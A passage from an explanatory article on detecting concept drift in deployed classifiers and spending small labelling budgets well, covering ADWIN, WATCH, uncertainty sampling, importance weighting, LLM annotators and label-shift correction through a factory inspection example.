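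ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent errors and considers different ways to cut it into an older part and a newer part. If the average error of the two parts differs by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. In the basic version, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, the threshold for parts with n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub> labels is

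√[½ × (1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>) × ln(4n/δ)]

Here n is the total number of labels in the window, and δ controls the false alarm rate. A common setting for δ is 0.002.

This threshold is conservative. With 1,000 labels in each part, the two averages have to differ by 12.3 percentage points. A jump from 10% to 17.5% would reach the threshold only with about 2,900 labels in each part. Practical versions use the variance of the errors to set a lower threshold, but they still need far more labels than a single test planned in advance.

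### How many labels does it take?

Such a planned test gives a useful minimum. Suppose the operator knows that the old error rate was p<sub>0</sub> and wants to detect a rise to p<sub>1</sub>. The test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and detect the rise 80% of the time if it has happened. The number of labels required is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²

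The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 17.5% takes about 118 labels, while detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 670, because the number of labels grows roughly with the inverse square of the rise. The factory tests 1% of its parts, so collecting 670 labels takes 67,000 parts, or nearly seven weeks of production, and the tests cost $3,350.

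A label delay adds to this:

time to detection = label delay + labels needed / labels per week

If the laboratory takes three weeks to return each result, the smaller rise takes almost ten weeks to detect. For the first three of those weeks, every result that comes back is for a part made before the drift.

The calculation assumes favourable conditions: the operator picks parts at random, the parts are independent, the error jumps at once and stays at its new level, and the operator knows the old error rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate the old rate from labels, detecting the smaller rise takes about 1,400 labels from each period instead of 670 from the new period alone.

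The operator in this example also runs only one test, at a time chosen in advance. In practice, nobody knows when drift will start, so a real operator has to keep testing. Testing a fresh batch of parts every week at the 5% level gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per test. Detecting the rise to 13% then takes about 1,640 labels in a single batch.

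Even with plenty of labels, an operator learns only the model's total error. That error can rise when no new model would do better, and it can stay the same when a new model would reduce it.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that the operator can check after every label without accumulating false alarms. The monitor is also designed to ignore harmless virtual drift.

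For each new labelled item, WATCH calculates the prediction error. The item's p-value is the share of items with a larger error in a reference set that includes the new item, with ties broken at random. Without drift, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the model gets worse, small p-values become more common.

The alarm rule is easiest to understand as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 dollar, and each new p-value multiplies the gambler's money by

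1 + ε × (p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. Setting ε to −1 is a bet on small p-values. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The gambler can also divide the money between several bets. Without drift, the average multiplier is exactly 1 for every bet, so no strategy can expect a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches c dollars to 1/c. If the alarm goes off at 100 dollars, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs.

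Used this way, the monitor would also react to harmless virtual drift, so WATCH runs a second monitor that uses only the inputs. When the second monitor detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the reference items to match the new inputs. If P(Y|X) is unchanged and the weights are right, the p-values stay evenly spread and the first monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues made the mix of people drift without harming the predictions. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The ordinary version of the monitor raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not.

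They then created real drift in three datasets and counted the labelled items that arrived before the alarm. They compared WATCH with an earlier method that directly tracks how often the intervals miss the true value, and set both to a false alarm rate of at most 1%:

| Dataset | WATCH | Direct tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

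Some of this advantage depends on the type of guarantee. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on false alarms over an infinite future can be stricter than an operator needs, so they also tested versions that only keep the average time between false alarms above 20,000 items. With these versions, WATCH was clearly faster only on superconductors, where its delay was 143 items, compared with 193 for direct tracking. The delays were closer on medical spending (102 items for WATCH and 111 for direct tracking) and bicycle hire (156 and 154).

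These experiments also provide every label immediately. If only 1% of items had labels, 116 labels would take 11,600 items to arrive.

The two monitors together are supposed to identify the cause of an alarm. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the diagnosis is real drift. If both do, the diagnosis is virtual drift too extreme for the weights to correct. The first diagnosis is reasonable when the input monitor has had enough data, but the second is doubtful because mixed drift would also set off both alarms. The main monitor tests two assumptions together, that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that the weights are accurate, so its alarm can't show which is false.

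The theory behind WATCH also needed a correction. The first four versions of the paper omitted the condition that the next item may depend on which items came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. The condition always holds for the hypothesis WATCH tests, so its results don't change.

### Detectors on streams with few labels

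Alencar and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of detectors on streams with late or missing labels. They generated seven types of artificial stream, each 100,000 items long, with drifts at items 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000. Each drift was either abrupt or spread over 500 items. They removed 95% to 99% of the labels in one experiment, and in another kept all the labels but delayed them by 1,000 to 10,000 items. They tested 16 detectors, including variants, and repeated each setting 30 times. Whenever a detector raised an alarm, the model restarted from scratch.

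In one example stream, late labels reduced the model's accuracy from 81% to 66%, partly because the model took longer to recover after each drift.

The table below covers abrupt drift on two of the streams, Mixed and Waveform, in the hardest version of each experiment. Each cell shows the median number of drifts the detector found, out of four, followed by its median total number of alarms.

| Detector | Mixed, 99% missing | Mixed, 10,000 late | Waveform, 99% missing | Waveform, 10,000 late |
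|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 4 / 378.5 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| ADWIN | 4 / 348 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| HDDM-W | 4 / 368.5 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 10 |
| ECDD | 4 / 416 | 4 / 119.5 | 1 / 74 | 4 / 153 |
| Wilcoxon test | 4 / 2,492 | 4 / 2,447 | 4 / 2,563.5 | 4 / 2,473 |
| STUDD | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

HDDM-W and ECDD use averages that give more weight to recent errors. The Wilcoxon test compares the ranks of values in two short windows, which here hold ten items each. STUDD is the label-free method that compares a teacher model with a student model.

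Alencar and colleagues conclude that most detectors raise far too many false alarms when labels are missing. DDM, for example, raised more than 200 alarms in total, but only four were correct detections.

But these totals can't be counts of separate alarms. With 99% of the labels missing, only about 1,000 labels arrive in the whole stream. DDM needs at least 30 labels after each restart before it can raise an alarm, so it could raise at most 33, but the reported median on the Mixed stream is 378.5.

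Alencar and colleagues don't explain how they counted alarms. Their program probably checked for an alarm at every item, although the detector's output could change only when a label arrived. Labels arrive every 100 items on average, so the program would count one alarm about 100 times. DDM's count of 378.5 would then represent about four alarms, close to the ideal of one for each of the four drifts.

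The Wilcoxon test's results fit this explanation. Its total of 2,492 would represent about 25 alarms in 1,000 labels, or one every 40 labels. In the experiment with late labels, where each item brings a new label and each alarm would count once, the test raised 2,447 alarms in about 90,000 labels, or one every 37. So the test does raise too many alarms. It found all four drifts because, with alarms this frequent, one will soon follow any event.

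If this is right, the experiment is poor evidence that missing labels cause false alarms, but better evidence that they cause detectors to miss drifts. On one of the two Agrawal streams, DDM and ADWIN each found all four drifts when the labels were late, but only one when 99% of the labels were missing. This is expected from the sample-size calculation, because only about 200 labels then arrive between drifts, and detecting a rise in error from 10% to 13% takes 670 even with a single planned test.

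The reported detection times have a similar problem. With labels 10,000 items late, the median delay for the Wilcoxon test on the Mixed stream is 0.04 items. The researchers seem to have divided the total delay by the number of alarms instead of the number of drifts, so a detector with many false alarms appears to be fast. ADWIN raised exactly four alarms on this stream, so its figure should be reliable. It took 10,032 items, 10,000 for the first relevant label to arrive and another 32 to detect the change.

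By ADWIN's basic formula, the error would have to jump by more than 50 percentage points for the detector to react after only 32 labels. Drifts that large are useful for comparing detectors, but the results don't measure how well the same detectors would find a rise of a few points.

The totals and delays in the table for gradual drift with missing labels almost match those for gradual drift with late labels. This may be a copying error, which makes the missing-label results less useful.

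STUDD found no drift on any of the seven streams when 99% of the labels were missing. Part of the reason is the kind of drift in the streams. The Agrawal generator, for instance, creates drift by switching the rule that assigns labels, and a label-free detector can't find such a drift if the inputs stay the same.

### When accuracy flatters a detector

Many researchers judge a detector by the accuracy of the model it controls instead of counting its alarms. Alencar and colleagues list 20 detectors or groups of detectors for scarce labels. For seven of these, the original researchers measured only the model's performance.

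Albert Bifet criticised this practice in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). As Alencar and colleagues summarise the argument, high accuracy may come from frequent retraining, which hides the detector's failures and wastes resources.

Suppose the factory had free labels for every part, and that alloy A's fault rate jumped to 60% halfway through the year. One detector raises a single alarm, a week after the jump. Another raises an alarm every Monday, regardless of the data. Both lead to a new model within about a week of the jump, so the accuracy over the year is nearly the same. But the second detector causes 52 retrainings instead of one, and its alarms contain no information about drift.

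Accuracy also depends on the model. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it responded to drift. If two research groups pair their detectors with different classifiers, any difference in accuracy may come mostly from the classifiers. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) makes a similar point and compares eight measures of detection quality with classifier performance on seven kinds of synthetic stream.

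More direct measures include the average time to detect a drift, the share of drifts missed and the average time between false alarms. They have to be read together, since the Wilcoxon test would get a perfect score if judged only on missed drifts. They also require known drift times, which few real streams have. Without them, a researcher can compare the detector with a fixed timetable that retrains the model equally often. If both give the same accuracy, the detector's alarms were no better than the timetable for deciding when to retrain.

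## Which items should be labelled when the budget is small?

The operator of the inspection line has so far picked the week's 100 test parts at random. Choosing them more carefully might get more out of the same 500 dollars, but the best choice depends on whether the labels are meant to estimate the model's current error, find where P(Y|X) has changed, or train a replacement.

### What the labels are for

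Suppose alloy C has grown to 2% of production, or 200 parts a week, while alloys A and B keep their 4-to-1 ratio. The classifier accepts every C part, although 60% of them are faulty. The operator could divide the 100 tests in several ways:

| Purpose | Alloy A | Alloy B | Alloy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular (random sample) | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| Estimate the total error as precisely as possible | 63 | 33 | 4 |
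| Watch each alloy equally closely for a change | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Learn how to classify alloy C | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The split for estimating error follows a standard rule from survey sampling, which gives each alloy tests in proportion to P(x) × √[r(x) × (1 − r(x))]. The standard error of the estimate is 2.7 percentage points with this split and 3.1 with a random sample. A random sample is therefore nearly as good, and the operator can use it without knowing the error rates beforehand.

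Random sampling is much worse at finding a change in a rare alloy. Detecting a given change in fault rate takes the same number of tests however rare the alloy is, and two C parts a week are far too few.

For training, a label is useful if it could change a prediction. Labelling a few more A parts won't change one, because 95% of them are sound. If the operator tests 100 C parts, there is a 97% chance that most will be faulty, which would correct the classifier's mistake. A random sample would take about a year to include 100 C parts. But testing only C parts can't reveal a change in A or B, and would measure an error of about 60%, while the error for the whole line is 11%.

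### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling labels the items on which the model is least confident. These usually lie near the decision boundary, where a few labels can show that the boundary is in the wrong place. If the data doesn't drift, uncertainty sampling often produces a good model from fewer labels than random sampling does.

If the data does drift, the model's confidence may be out of date. Take a different classifier for the same factory, which reads only the casting temperature:

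| Temperature | Parts a week | Fault rate | Prediction | Confidence | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool (700–720 degrees) | 6,000 | 2% | Sound | 98% | 120 |
| Middle (720–735 degrees) | 2,000 | 40% | Sound | 60% | 800 |
| Hot (735–750 degrees) | 2,000 | 95% | Faulty | 95% | 100 |

The model's error is 10.2%. Uncertainty sampling uses all 100 tests on middle parts and finds about 40 mistakes. Then the factory changes its moulds, cool metal starts to crack in them, and the fault rate of cool parts rises to 60%. The model's error rises to 45%, but the tests still find about 40 mistakes a week, because the fault rate of middle parts hasn't changed. Retraining on these labels doesn't help, because none of them is for a cool part. The new model is as confident about cool parts as the old one was, so the next 100 tests go to middle parts again.

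Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) warn in *Active Learning With Drifting Streaming Data* that uncertainty sampling can miss changes far from the decision boundary. They propose three strategies. The first only adjusts the confidence threshold to make the labelling budget last, so it can still miss these changes. The second multiplies the threshold by a random number for each item, so that even confident predictions are sometimes checked. The third randomly splits the stream in two and uses uncertainty sampling on one part and random sampling on the other. The model learns from both sets of labels, but the drift detector uses only those from the random sample.

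Choosing a small share of the tests at random can be enough to find a large change. Suppose the operator picks 20 parts at random and uses the other 80 tests on middle parts. The 20 random tests would include three or more faulty cool parts about once in 600 weeks before the drift, and in 99% of weeks after it.

### Weighting the labels

This mixed sample contains far too many middle parts, so its plain share of mistakes is misleading. Before the drift it would be about 34%, more than three times the true error. The operator can correct this, because the sampling plan fixes each part's chance of a test. Write π<sub>i</sub> for the probability that item i gets a label, ℓ<sub>i</sub> for the 0-or-1 loss on it and N for the number of items. Then

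estimated error = (1/N) × sum over labelled items of ℓ<sub>i</sub> / π<sub>i</sub>

Item i enters the sum with probability π<sub>i</sub> and adds ℓ<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub> when it does, so on average it adds ℓ<sub>i</sub>. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated samples is the true error.

In the mixed plan, every part has a 0.2% chance of a random test, and each middle part has a further 4% chance. Each mistake found on a cool or hot part therefore counts as 1/0.002, or 500 mistakes, and each one found on a middle part counts as 1/0.042, or about 24. After the drift, the tests find 7.2 mistakes on cool parts in an average week, which count as 3,600. The middle parts add 800 and the hot parts add 100, giving the correct total of 4,500 mistakes in 10,000 parts.

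The estimate is unbiased but not very precise, because a single mistake on a cool part moves it by 5 percentage points. If the factory decides independently for each part whether to test it, the standard error after the drift is about 14 points. It would be about 7 points if every part had the same 1% chance of being tested.

Weighting also requires every item to have some chance of being labelled. Pure uncertainty sampling never labels the items the model is confident about, so no weight can correct for their absence. Weighting that corrects error estimates also may not help with training. In the bank fraud study, inverse weighting made the model worse.

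### When more labels make a wrong choice more certain

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, give a formula for the harm that biased sampling does when someone uses labels to choose between two models. Let Δ be the better model's true advantage in accuracy and m the number of labels. Let b be the bias that comes from the choice of items, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' results on a single item. If the measured advantage is normally distributed and the operator picks whichever model looks better, the expected extra error is

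Δ × Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so the Φ term is the chance of picking the worse model. As labels accumulate, this chance shrinks towards 0 if Δ + b is positive, but grows towards 1 if the bias is large enough to make Δ + b negative.

Suppose the factory retrains its temperature classifier after the moulds change, and that the new model can only set a single temperature above which it rejects parts. The best cut-off is now below 700 degrees, so it rejects everything. Its error is 37%, compared with 45% for the old model, which makes Δ 8 percentage points. On middle parts alone, however, the new model is wrong 60% of the time and the old one 40%. If the operator tests only middle parts, Δ + b is minus 20 points. The formula then gives these chances of keeping the worse model:

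| Labels | Random parts | Middle parts only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 74% |
| 100 | 18% | 98% |
| 400 | 4% | Over 99.9% |

After 400 tests on middle parts, the operator would have what looks like overwhelming evidence for the wrong model.

### Two years of network traffic

Azizi, Okui and colleagues compared sampling rules on data that had drifted naturally in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026). They recorded network traffic from 21 types of smart device, such as speakers, cameras and plugs, and trained a classifier to recognise each device using traffic from the last three months of 2021. They then retrained it every week through 2022 and 2023, adding the new traffic they had labelled. Labelling all the new traffic would have taken about 33,000 labels a week.

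One study's drift detector flags traffic with features that are unusual for the predicted device. Labelling only the flagged traffic missed some new traffic patterns. In the week from 30 July 2022, the F1 score for one smart speaker, the Google Nest Mini, fell from 0.938 to 0.446. A week later, after retraining, it was still only 0.389 because the flagged items covered only some of the speaker's new patterns.

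Over the two years, random selection achieved an average F1 score of 0.965 and the flagged items 0.917. This isn't a fair comparison, though, because the random sample included 10.15% of the traffic and the flagged items only 2.66%. A second experiment is more informative, because it limits most of the rules to 0.1% of the traffic:

| Rule | Share labelled | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, constant rate | 0.1% | 0.8970 |
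| Least confident items | 0.1% | 0.8845 |
| Least confident items for each predicted device | 0.123% | 0.8905 |
| Random items, more when the detector flags more | 0.0826% | 0.8934 |
| Random items, more when confidence is low | 0.0867% | 0.8942 |
| Random items, rate chosen at random each week | 0.0501% | 0.8797 |

With the same number of labels, random sampling beat uncertainty sampling by 0.0125, about three times the standard deviation across random runs. This is good evidence against pure uncertainty sampling on a drifting stream, although it comes from one dataset and one type of classifier.

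Azizi and colleagues also conclude that the labelling rate should follow the measured drift, since the detector-led rate came close to the full budget's score with 17% fewer labels. The evidence for this is weaker, because the randomly chosen rates they compare it with used about 40% fewer labels than the detector-led rate. A constant rate of 0.0826% would be the decisive comparison, as it would use the same number of labels. A straight line between the random-sampling results at 0.0501% and 0.1% gives an F1 score of 0.891 at that rate. The detector-led result is only 0.002 higher, which is less than the variation between runs. The saving is also small in absolute terms, at roughly 590 labels over two years, or six a week.

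### When to buy labels

Other work better supports the idea that timing matters. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) studies image classifiers that update themselves as new images arrive, with a label for at most half of the batches. Its method requests a label when the model is confident about an unusually large share of the batch, on the theory that the model can then learn from a correction more reliably. Within that batch, it selects the image whose predicted probabilities have moved furthest from their recent average.

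The researchers tested the timing of label requests separately by keeping the rule for choosing images fixed. Their timing consistently did better than spacing the labels evenly or at random. On one benchmark, the full method had an error of 57.2% with at most one label for every two batches, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that used one label per batch.

Aguiar and Cano vary the labelling budget in response to detected drift. Any such rule needs a minimum rate of random labels, because a signal that doesn't use labels would miss pure real drift.

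### When to stop buying labels

Zhang and colleagues built a system, PORTAL, that decides when further labels aren't worth collecting. For each batch of images, it chooses between several versions of a classifier whose predictions are already fixed. Labelling one image tests every version at once, but the label can distinguish two versions only if they disagree about that image.

PORTAL stops labelling when the remaining labels could not change its choice of version. In the simplest case, two versions disagree about one group of similar images. If one version has been right 12 more times than the other and the budget allows only 10 more labels, the other can't catch up. PORTAL then stops, even if the operator is still unsure which version is better. It also stops when the largest expected accuracy gain from more labels is worth less than the next label costs.

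On a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, PORTAL used 85.6 labels on average. A rule that kept labelling until confidence was high used 392.8 and reached about the same accuracy. PORTAL's stopping rule with randomly chosen images used 132.8, so the stopping rule saved more labels than the choice of images did.

In another test, with artificially corrupted images, PORTAL needed 612 labels to match the accuracy of a method that used 7,065. But one fixed version of the classifier used no labels and was slightly more accurate than both (79.7%, compared with 79.3% for PORTAL).

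PORTAL's stopping rule can fail under real drift because it treats old labels as current evidence. Zhang and colleagues simulated a stream in which the correct labels suddenly reversed while the inputs and predictions stayed the same. PORTAL still counted all the old evidence, which made its choice look settled, so it requested no new labels and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. When they multiplied the old counts by 0.9 at each step, accuracy recovered to 67.7%.

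They also tested a version that reserves some labels for periodic checks and requests more after a surprising result. With at most 120 labels, it returned to the best choice within ten batches in 92% of streams with a sudden change and 80% of streams with a gradual change. In some tests, they deliberately labelled unusual images more often, then used the known sampling probabilities to correct for the uneven sampling.

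One experiment used the same labels both to choose between versions of a model and to train a better one. Each method had 393 labels. The trained version reached about 73% accuracy whether the labels came from random images, from images on which the versions disagreed, or from PORTAL's mixture of targeted and random images. But the methods differed in how often they then selected that version, so accuracy in deployment was 65.9% with randomly chosen images, 70.3% with images on which the versions disagreed and 72.6% with PORTAL. In this case, the choice of images mattered much more for deciding which version to use than for training.

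### Monthly budgets for malware detection

In malware detection, the budget is an analyst's time. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) puts an analyst's capacity at about 80 programs a day and tests budgets of 50 to 250 labels a month, or up to about three days' work.

SEED, a method from Amalapuram and colleagues, starts with several months of data in which 20% of the programs have labels. Each month after that, it uses a neural network's internal representations to compare new programs with stored examples of harmless software and malware. The researchers found that labelling the programs furthest from the stored examples made the classifier worse. Most of those programs were harmless, because harmless software is more common and also changes over time, so the classifier became biased towards calling programs harmless. SEED therefore uses half the labelling budget on the programs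 closest to the stored harmless ones and half on those closest to the stored malware.

The table shows how well SEED detected malware in the later months, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve and averaged over those months. A high score means the classifier found most of the malware with few false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Labels a month | BODMAS (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) | APIGraph (Android) |
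|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 150 | 0.782 | 0.855 | 0.934 |
| 200 | 0.777 | 0.879 | 0.938 |
| 250 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.944 |

Using five times as many labels improved the scores by only 0.039 on AndroZoo and 0.029 on APIGraph, with no clear trend on BODMAS. An earlier method with the same share of early labels scored only 0.52 to 0.61 on BODMAS but did slightly better than SEED on APIGraph. The two methods train their classifiers differently as well as choosing different programs, so these results don't show how much SEED's choice of programs contributed to its scores.

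Wrong labels lowered scores far more than a small budget did. On APIGraph, with 5% of the early data labelled, SEED scored 0.888 using 50 correct labels a month. Its score fell to 0.683 when the researchers reversed 20% of the labels and to 0.359 when they reversed 40%. Waiting a month before using new labels raised these scores to about 0.89, but only if the labels had become accurate by then, as the researchers assumed.

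### Language models as annotators

A language model can label text or images much more cheaply than an expert, but some of its labels will be wrong. A small set of trusted labels can correct the resulting bias. Suppose the factory uses a language model to label each part on the inspection line from a photograph, at 1 cent a part. Provisional labels for all 10,000 parts then cost 100 dollars a week. The factory also breaks 100 random parts, as before.

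Write ℓ<sub>i</sub> for the classifier's loss on part i according to the true label, and ℓ̃<sub>i</sub> for its loss according to the language model's label. Then

estimated error = average of ℓ̃<sub>i</sub> over all parts + average of (ℓ<sub>i</sub> − ℓ̃<sub>i</sub>) over the broken parts

Suppose the classifier disagrees with the language model on 12% of all parts, and the language model mislabels four of the 100 broken parts. The classifier was right on three of those four, so the comparison counted three errors that the classifier hadn't made. Both were wrong on the fourth, so the comparison missed one error. The net overcount is two in 100, so the estimate falls by 2 percentage points to 10%.

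If the broken parts are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the language model is, but its precision depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong about 4% of parts, the standard error is 2 points, compared with 3 for the broken parts alone. If it is wrong about more than roughly 9%, this formula gives a less precise estimate than using the broken parts alone and ignoring the photographs.

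*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also corrects language-model labels with a limited number of human checks. Its method is designed for people who look at results as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough, a practice that invalidates ordinary confidence intervals.

*DALL* (2026) argues for human oversight of automatic labelling, citing experiments in which small models trained on a few well-chosen expert labels quickly became more accurate annotators than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is several generations behind current models, so this result may no longer hold. The paper also warns that people may trust automatic labels too readily, a concern that applies to newer models too.

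Labelling errors can also bias a comparison between two models. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses a language model to judge answers from two other models, and notes that its assumptions hold only if the judge is equally accurate for both. On a drifting stream, an annotator with outdated knowledge would tend to agree with an outdated classifier, making it look better than it is. This corresponds to a negative b in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

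There is little direct evidence on how language-model annotators perform on drifting streams. The closest study is *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), which gave OLMo models reading passages that people had edited over time. The models answered fewer questions correctly as the passages moved further from their earlier versions, and step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent the decline. In these tests the inputs had changed, but the answers were still in the text. An annotator may do worse when the correct labels have changed for a reason the input doesn't reveal.

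Suppose alloy A's fault rate rises from 5% to 60% because of internal cracks that don't show in photographs. The classifier's true error rises from 10% to 54%, but the language model still labels most A parts as sound, so it still disagrees with the classifier on only 12% of parts. If the operator has stopped breaking parts and reuses the old correction of minus 2 points, the estimated error stays at 10%. With 100 newly broken parts, the correction becomes about plus 42 points and the estimate is right on average. Its standard error is about 5.5 points, slightly larger than the 5 points the operator would get from the broken parts alone.

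## When will a retrained model beat the old one?

Training a new model from scratch is only one possible response to drift, and usually the one that needs the most labels. The table lists the main alternatives:

| What has changed | Response | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, and the model already makes the best prediction for each | Keep the model | None |
| The mix of inputs, and the model is too simple to fit all of them at once | Refit it on reweighted old data | None |
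| The frequency of each label, but not the inputs that come with it | Correct the model's probabilities | None |
| The overall level of risk, but not which items are riskiest | Recalibrate | Some |
| The best prediction for familiar inputs | Retrain on recent data | Many |
| The range of inputs, which now includes unfamiliar ones | Collect data on the new inputs | Some, all from those inputs |

The responses that need no new labels all depend on an assumption about P(Y|X) or P(X|Y), and unlabelled data can't confirm it.

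### Reweighting old data

Under virtual drift the old labels are still valid, so an analyst can refit the model on them. Each old item gets the weight w(x) = P<sub>new</sub>(x) / P<sub>old</sub>(x), as it did for estimating the current error. The refitted model is the one that minimises

(1/n) × sum over old items of w(x<sub>i</sub>) × loss on item i

After the moulds changed, 60% of cool parts, 40% of middle parts and 95% of hot parts were faulty. The temperature classifier can only reject all parts above a single cut-off. With 6,000 cool, 2,000 middle and 2,000 hot parts a week, the best cut-off rejects everything, which causes 3,700 mistakes. If the mix changes to 1,000 cool, 7,000 middle and 2,000 hot parts with the same fault rates, rejecting everything causes 4,700 mistakes, while rejecting only the hot parts causes 3,500. Refitting the classifier on the old parts, weighted by 1/6 for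 cool, 3.5 for middle and 1 for hot to match the new mix, finds the better cut-off without any new labels.

A classifier that could set a separate rule for each temperature band wouldn't need the weights, because it would accept middle parts and reject the others under either mix. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove a general version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit curves of many shapes. If the class of models contains the true relation, the fit converges to it whatever the weights. If it doesn't, the weights determine which approximation the fit converges to. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for many problems where the class contains the true relation, an ordinary fit to the old data is as good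 as any method up to a constant factor, and needs fewer examples than a weighted fit.

Weighting may also do little for large neural networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which the weights affected a deep network early in training but stopped mattering once it had separated the classes.

Reweighting can fail here for the same reasons as it does in estimating error: P(Y|X) may have changed, or the new inputs may have been absent or rare in the old data. The effective sample size shows how far a fit depends on a few heavily weighted items:

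effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) warns that weighting may fail when the effective sample size is small. If alloy C grows from 0.2% to 30% of production, 10,000 old parts have an effective sample size of only about 220 after weighting.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a compromise that raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half increases the effective sample size here to about 7,400. But the C parts then have less than 3% of the total weight instead of 30%, so the refitted model hardly adapts to them. The operator would do better to test more C parts.

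### Correcting for label shift

Label shift usually changes P(Y|X), which makes it real drift, but an analyst can correct it without new labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model trained to find pneumonia in X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it. In January, the model suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The true share may be higher, because the model was trained on data in which pneumonia was rare and will tend to underestimate it in doubtful cases.

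If P(X|Y) is fixed, the corrected probability of each label is

P<sub>new</sub>(y|x) is proportional to P<sub>old</sub>(y|x) × P<sub>new</sub>(y) / P<sub>old</sub>(y)

The unknown part is the last ratio, w(y). Let C be a table of the share of old items with each combination of predicted and true label, and let μ be the share of new items that get each prediction. Then μ = C × w, and so

w = C<sup>−1</sup> × μ

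Suppose alloy B falls from 20% to 10.8% of parts on the inspection line. The classifier rejects exactly the B parts, so the equations are

0.14 × w(faulty) + 0.06 × w(sound) = 0.108

0.04 × w(faulty) + 0.76 × w(sound) = 0.892

The solution is w(faulty) = 0.28 and w(sound) = 1.16, which means the overall fault rate has fallen from 18% to 5%. The corrected fault rate for alloy B is 36%, so the classifier should start accepting B parts. This lowers its error from 8.1% to 5%.

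The correction does harm if the drift is virtual. Suppose alloy B has become rarer but 70% of B parts are still faulty. The recorded inputs are the same as under real drift, so the equations give the same answer and the classifier again starts to accept B parts, which raises its error from 7.7% to 12.0%. Testing 20 B parts would usually show which kind of drift has occurred, since about 14 would be faulty if it is virtual and about 7 if it is real.

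Lipton and colleagues also require that every current label occurred in the old data and that C has an inverse. C has no inverse if the classifier can't distinguish two of the labels at all. If the classifier can barely distinguish them, small sampling errors in C and μ cause large errors in w.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, review a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It starts from a guess at the label frequencies, corrects every item's probabilities to match, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This has usually been more accurate than inverting C, but it needs the model's probabilities to be correct for every label. Zhang and colleagues instead start from the model's most confident predictions and update the frequencies one item at a time. Their method needs only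 the top label to be right after each update, and it gave better estimates than the older method on two standard sets of images.

### Recalibration

With a modest number of labels, an analyst can keep the old model and adjust only its probabilities. For two labels, the usual adjustment is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing only the intercept, a, multiplies the odds for every item by the same factor. This has the same form as the correction for label shift, except that recent labels determine the factor. The adjustment can't help if the order of risk has changed, for instance if A parts have become more likely to be faulty than B parts.

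In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared recalibration with retraining on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model from transplants in 2007–2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Each quarter had about 456 patients, of whom about 60 died. Retraining meant estimating 15 parameters from those patients, while recalibration meant estimating one or two.

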